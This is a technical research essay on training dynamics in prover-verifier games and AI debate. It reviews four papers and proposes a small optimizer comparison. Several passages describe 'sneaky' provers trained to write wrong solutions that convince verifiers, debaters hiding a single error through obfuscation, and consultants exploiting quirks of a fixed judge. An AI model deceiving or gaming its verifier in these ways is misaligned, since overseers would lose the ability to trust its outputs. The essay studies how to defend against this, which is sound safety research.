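In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained small networks in pairs, a verifier to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and a prover to send it a message arguing for "yes" whatever the truth is. As in a GAN, the prover's gradient passes directly through the verifier.

Anil and colleagues used Adam with alternating updates, citing an analysis that found alternating gradient steps as good as more sophisticated methods for adversarial games. In their first task, where the prover reports a single bit, they kept Adam's default settings, including β1 = 0.9, and made five verifier updates per prover update. In their second task, where the prover tells the verifier where to look in a small image, they started with one update each and allowed up to 15 prover updates once the verifier was doing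 well. They suspected that optimizers developed for GANs could help but left this to future work. β1 is not among the settings they list as tuned.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. In each round, a verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. PPO then trains a prover against the finished verifier. The prover is one network with two prompts, a "helpful" one for writing correct solutions that convince the verifier and a "sneaky" one for writing incorrect solutions that convince it. Each new round restarts both models from their original weights and changes only the verifier's training data, adding solutions from earlier provers. The paper uses ChatGPT's default post-training settings for the optimizer and learning rate.

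In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier question the prover over several turns. They trained small networks with PPO on a graph problem, then used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to check Python programs. For the language models, they used expert iteration, which fine-tunes each model on the conversations in which it earned a reward. They also discuss updates that anticipate the opponent's learning, such as LOLA, but didn't use them and acknowledge this as a limitation.

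In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted, and it stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The debaters learned from pairs of their own speeches through a variant of DPO that accounts for the judge's confidence.

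| System | Training method | Schedule | Pull or smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, one-bit task | Adam, β1 = 0.9 | alternating, 5 verifier updates per prover update | none listed |
| Anil and colleagues, image task | Adam | alternating, 1 to 15 prover updates per verifier update | smoothed labels for the verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues | supervised verifier, PPO prover | in turn, both restarted every round | small pull towards the starting model |
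| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | PPO for each agent | 5,000 steps | small entropy bonus |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, code | expert iteration | 8 rounds, restarted each time | none listed |
| Arnesen and colleagues | DPO variant, fixed judge | 2 rounds, restarted each time | pull of strength 0.5 |

### Fluctuation and collapse

None of the four papers reports a clear cycle, but their measurements could have missed one. On the image task, Anil and colleagues saw the verifier's performance fluctuate throughout training, which either rotation or noise could cause. They report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. Arnesen and colleagues rate each checkpoint with a single Elo score, which can't show a cycle among models. They also train in two rounds that restart from the same weights, which leaves little time for a cycle to develop.

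The clearest failure was in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, where the verifier in the debate setting came to reject almost everything. Expert iteration keeps only the conversations in which the verifier guessed correctly, so it amplifies any initial bias. Suppose half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 30% of those and rejects 90% of the faulty ones. It then guesses correctly in 60% of conversations, and three quarters of these are rejections, so the next round teaches it to reject more often.

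A verifier trained without any prover showed the same problem, so rotation between players can't be the main cause. Hammond and Adam-Day largely fixed it by replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in a share of the training data that started at 80% and fell to zero. This improved worst-case performance for every protocol.

Kirchner and colleagues also had problems that an optimizer probably couldn't have prevented. Under one reward design, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 when it should have risen. They suspect the helpful and sneaky roles developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognize the style without finding the error. A very small classifier could indeed tell the two roles apart throughout training. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable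 and produced poor solutions, although they can't rule out badly chosen settings.

### What differs from GAN training

In these systems, the judge or verifier often stays fixed while its opponent learns, whereas a GAN's discriminator changes constantly. Training a prover against a fixed verifier is ordinary optimization with no moving opponent to predict, so cycles can arise only from one round to the next.

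Suppose a prover can hide an error in either of two steps, and the verifier can check only one. If each new verifier learns only from the latest prover, it checks the step where that prover hid its errors. The next prover then uses the other step, and this cycle can repeat forever. Training the verifier on a mixture of earlier provers, as Kirchner and colleagues do, counters this by showing it errors in both steps. Like weight averaging, the mixture uses the history of training to prevent overreactions to the latest opponent.

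When two debaters train against each other in front of a fixed judge, their training rotates only if the best argument depends on what the opponent argues. This dependence seems to have been weak in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it compared two sets of speeches written independently. It was also no less accurate in one-turn debates, where the debaters couldn't reply. If the judge mostly compares the strength of two independent speeches, the best speech is the same against any opponent, and extrapolation has little rotation to correct. Training could rotate more with debaters that are better at rebuttal.

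Sharing weights removes one of the simplest remedies for rotation. When one network plays both sides, every update changes both players at once, so they can't alternate updates or have separate learning rates. Debaters with separate networks can alternate, but whichever updates second needs new debates against its updated opponent. A verifier that only scores finished texts can update first and then rescore the same texts for the prover's update, so alternating doesn't require generating new ones.

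These sampling requirements change the comparison on the product game. With a budget of 100 batches of sampled games and a step size of 0.1, the optimistic update leaves about 36% of the initial squared distance from the equilibrium. Extragradient can make only 50 updates and leaves 61%. Alternating updates with β1 = −0.5 leave about half if the second player can reuse the first player's samples, but about 70% if it needs new ones.

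Generating new samples from language models takes a lot of compute. Each training debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment required nine speeches and four judgments, and a round used 2,504 debates, or about 22,500 speeches, on stories that can exceed 10,000 tokens. An extragradient method that ran a second set of debates at a trial point in each round would double the number of debates. An optimistic method could reuse the previous round's judgments, but its prediction would be one round out of date.

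The pull towards a reference model, which has no direct equivalent in GANs, works in the other direction by damping some of the rotation.

### Why the GAN record carries over only partly

GAN practice suggests tuning the existing settings before trying a new optimizer. Anil and colleagues used β1 = 0.9 on their one-bit task, while most well-known image GANs use zero. On the product game with alternating updates and a step size of 0.01, β1 = 0.9 increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 20% per 100 updates, while β1 = 0 causes no lasting growth. Changing β1, the pull or the learning rates requires no additional rollouts. A debate experiment that compared optimistic Adam with an untuned Adam would repeat the main weakness of the GAN studies.

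However, GAN developers' not adopting extrapolation is weaker evidence about debate, because they judge the images and usually discard the discriminator, and a generator can be useful far from an equilibrium. A verifier has to withstand provers it wasn't trained against. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, in their main protocol, a valid proof system is the same as an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the prover then responds as well as it can. Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues prove similar results under idealized assumptions. The original theoretical argument for debate likewise assumes that both debaters play optimally. Anil and colleagues warn that a prover-verifier system could behave unexpectedly if deployed before it reaches an equilibrium.

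Ordinary training has nevertheless produced fairly robust verifiers. Anil and colleagues froze their trained verifier, then either kept training the prover or optimized the prover's messages directly. On the image task, at least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers remained correct. That figure is optimistic because they selected the checkpoint using the same kind of test.

Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool each finished verifier, using three different rewards. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had 1% of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the initial round. A verifier with 0.1% remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. So a larger verifier and a better mixture of training data can reduce exploitability without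 a new optimizer, at least against attackers trained for up to 8,000 steps.

### What an optimizer cannot repair

In some games the equilibrium is dishonest or useless, and a better optimizer only reaches it faster. Anil and colleagues show that this happens when the prover commits to a strategy first and the verifier responds to it. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier learns to answer "no" with certainty whenever "no" is correct, which gives a prover that always wants "yes" an infinite loss. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is one bit. The prover therefore does best by saying nothing useful, and they prove that gradient descent reaches this outcome in a simple version of the game. If both players choose at once, the honest protocol is an equilibrium, but there can also be equilibria in which the verifier ignores every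 message.

A judge that can't detect a false argument is another problem outside the optimizer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into many smaller ones and answers exactly one wrongly. In the difficult case, neither debater can feasibly find the wrong answer, so the opponent has to challenge an answer almost at random, however well both have trained. The paper proposes changing the rules so that the opponent estimates how likely the answers are to be correct and doesn't have to find the error.

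Stronger optimization can also make a fixed judge less reliable. Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultants' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.51 with their success with another judge, compared with 0.98 for debaters. This suggests that the consultants learned to exploit tendencies specific to the training judge. When Kirchner and colleagues trained provers only to raise the verifier's score, the provers' accuracy eventually fell below 20% in many runs. An optimizer that made faster progress on the same reward could reach that point sooner.

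### A small game with a known honest equilibrium

Comparing optimizers requires a game whose honest equilibrium is known and whose training dynamics rotate. Anil and colleagues' one-bit task meets only the first requirement. Its prover is rewarded when the verifier answers 1, and it can send a truthful proof of the bit or an uninformative message, but it can't forge a proof. Once the verifier can interpret the proofs, the prover always gains by proving a 1 and withholding a 0. Because the direction that improves the prover's reward never reverses, there is little rotation for an optimizer to remove, and Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent finds the honest protocol. A tie between optimizers on this task would therefore be weak evidence that they perform equally well in games that do rotate.

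The example with two hidden steps is a better starting point. The prover writes a two-step calculation, either honestly or with an error in one step, and the verifier recomputes one step of its choice. The prover scores 0 for an honest solution, 1 for an undetected error, and −c for a detected error. The verifier's payoff is the negative of the prover's, so the game is zero-sum.

If the verifier checks step 1 with probability p, an error in step 2 earns the prover p − c(1 − p) on average, and an error in step 1 earns (1 − p) − cp. Neither error benefits the prover on average when p lies between 1/(1 + c) and c/(1 + c). At c = 1.5, honesty is the prover's best choice as long as the verifier checks each step at least 40% of the time. A verifier that checks step 1 80% of the time is exploitable, because an error in step 2 earns the prover 0.5 on average.

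The penalty c determines whether the prover is honest at equilibrium. If c is below 1, the prover always gains from at least one kind of error, so it cheats at equilibrium whatever optimizer it uses. If c is 9, cheating gains the prover nothing for any p between 10% and 90%, so p can cycle within that range during training without making the prover dishonest. With n steps and one check, honesty requires c to be at least n − 1. For a 100-step argument, the penalty for a detected error must be at least 99 times the gain from an undetected one. This is a simple version of the obfuscation problem, and changing the payoffs or the number of checks addresses it more directly than changing the optimizer.

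The game rotates whenever the prover cheats, because the verifier moves its checks towards the errors and the prover moves the errors away from the checks. The rotation slows as the prover becomes honest, but the verifier then loses its training signal, because every check gets the same reward. Noise or changes in shared weights could then shift the verifier's checks until cheating is rewarded again.

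### The comparison to run

The comparison uses small networks, c = 1.5 and five candidate learning rates for every configuration. Adam, optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam each run at β1 = 0.9, 0 and −0.5, so that no optimizer gets a wider search. Adam and optimistic Adam run with both simultaneous and alternating updates, since simultaneous updates resemble debaters with shared weights. ExtraAdam uses only simultaneous updates. This gives 15 configurations, or 30 with the reference pull on and off. Each configuration runs on three seeds per learning rate, then on ten new seeds at the chosen rate, for a total of 750 short runs.

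The prover writes the same number of calculations in every run, so ExtraAdam makes half as many updates if it samples new calculations at the trial point. With alternating updates, the verifier updates first and then rechecks the same calculations, so the prover doesn't have to write any more.

The pull needs its own baseline because it changes the equilibrium. If it draws both players towards choosing all their options equally often, with strength τ = 0.1, then at the new equilibrium the verifier checks both steps equally, but the prover still cheats about 14% of the time, even though cheating lowers its average payoff. This solution's exploitability in the original game is about 0.035, and no optimizer can go below that while the pull stays fixed.

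A rough prediction comes from calculating how mirror descent behaves near this solution, with exact gradients and the best step size for each method. Simultaneous steps need about 16 batches to halve the squared distance to the solution, the optimistic and extragradient updates need about three each, and alternating steps need about one. Extrapolation should therefore help most when the players can't alternate. Adam's scaling and sampling noise could change these numbers considerably.

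The main score is exploitability, measured at regular intervals so that one good checkpoint isn't mistaken for convergence when the players are cycling. To estimate it, the experimenter freezes one player and trains several new opponents against it from different starting weights. In this game, the exact exploitability can also be calculated from the frozen player's probabilities. Comparing the estimate with the exact value would show whether the new opponents find the frozen player's weaknesses, which matters for larger systems where no exact value is available. The same tests should cover an exponential moving average (EMA) of each player's weights and a mixture that picks a past checkpoint at random for each game.

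In a control version of the game, the prover must always include an error. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each step half the time, and the training dynamics are almost purely rotational. If extrapolation doesn't beat simultaneous Adam even in this version, the gradients are probably too noisy for the main comparison to be informative, and the batches should be larger.

| Result in the main game | Reading it favors |
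|---|---|
| Optimistic Adam or ExtraAdam ends with lower exploitability than Adam at every β1, under either update order and with averaging for all | extrapolation removes a rotation that other remedies leave |
| Adam with β1 = 0 or −0.5 matches them | ordinary Adam is enough when well tuned |
| The latest policies keep circling, but their averages are equally hard to exploit | averaging provides most of the benefit |
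| Adam with β1 = 0.9 does as well as the rest | rotation isn't what limits training in this game |

If extrapolation does better only with simultaneous updates and no pull, it would be worth testing on debaters that share weights, but there would be little reason to use it for a separate verifier whose updates can alternate with the prover's. If it does better only without averaging, a developer could keep Adam and average the policies.

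A follow-up with a small language model would add written arguments, shared weights and noisier gradients, which the first experiment leaves out. The prover could write out longer calculations while the verifier still recomputes one step, so the honest equilibrium would still be known. Only the best version of each optimizer would need to run again, with new learning rates and the same number of generated tokens.
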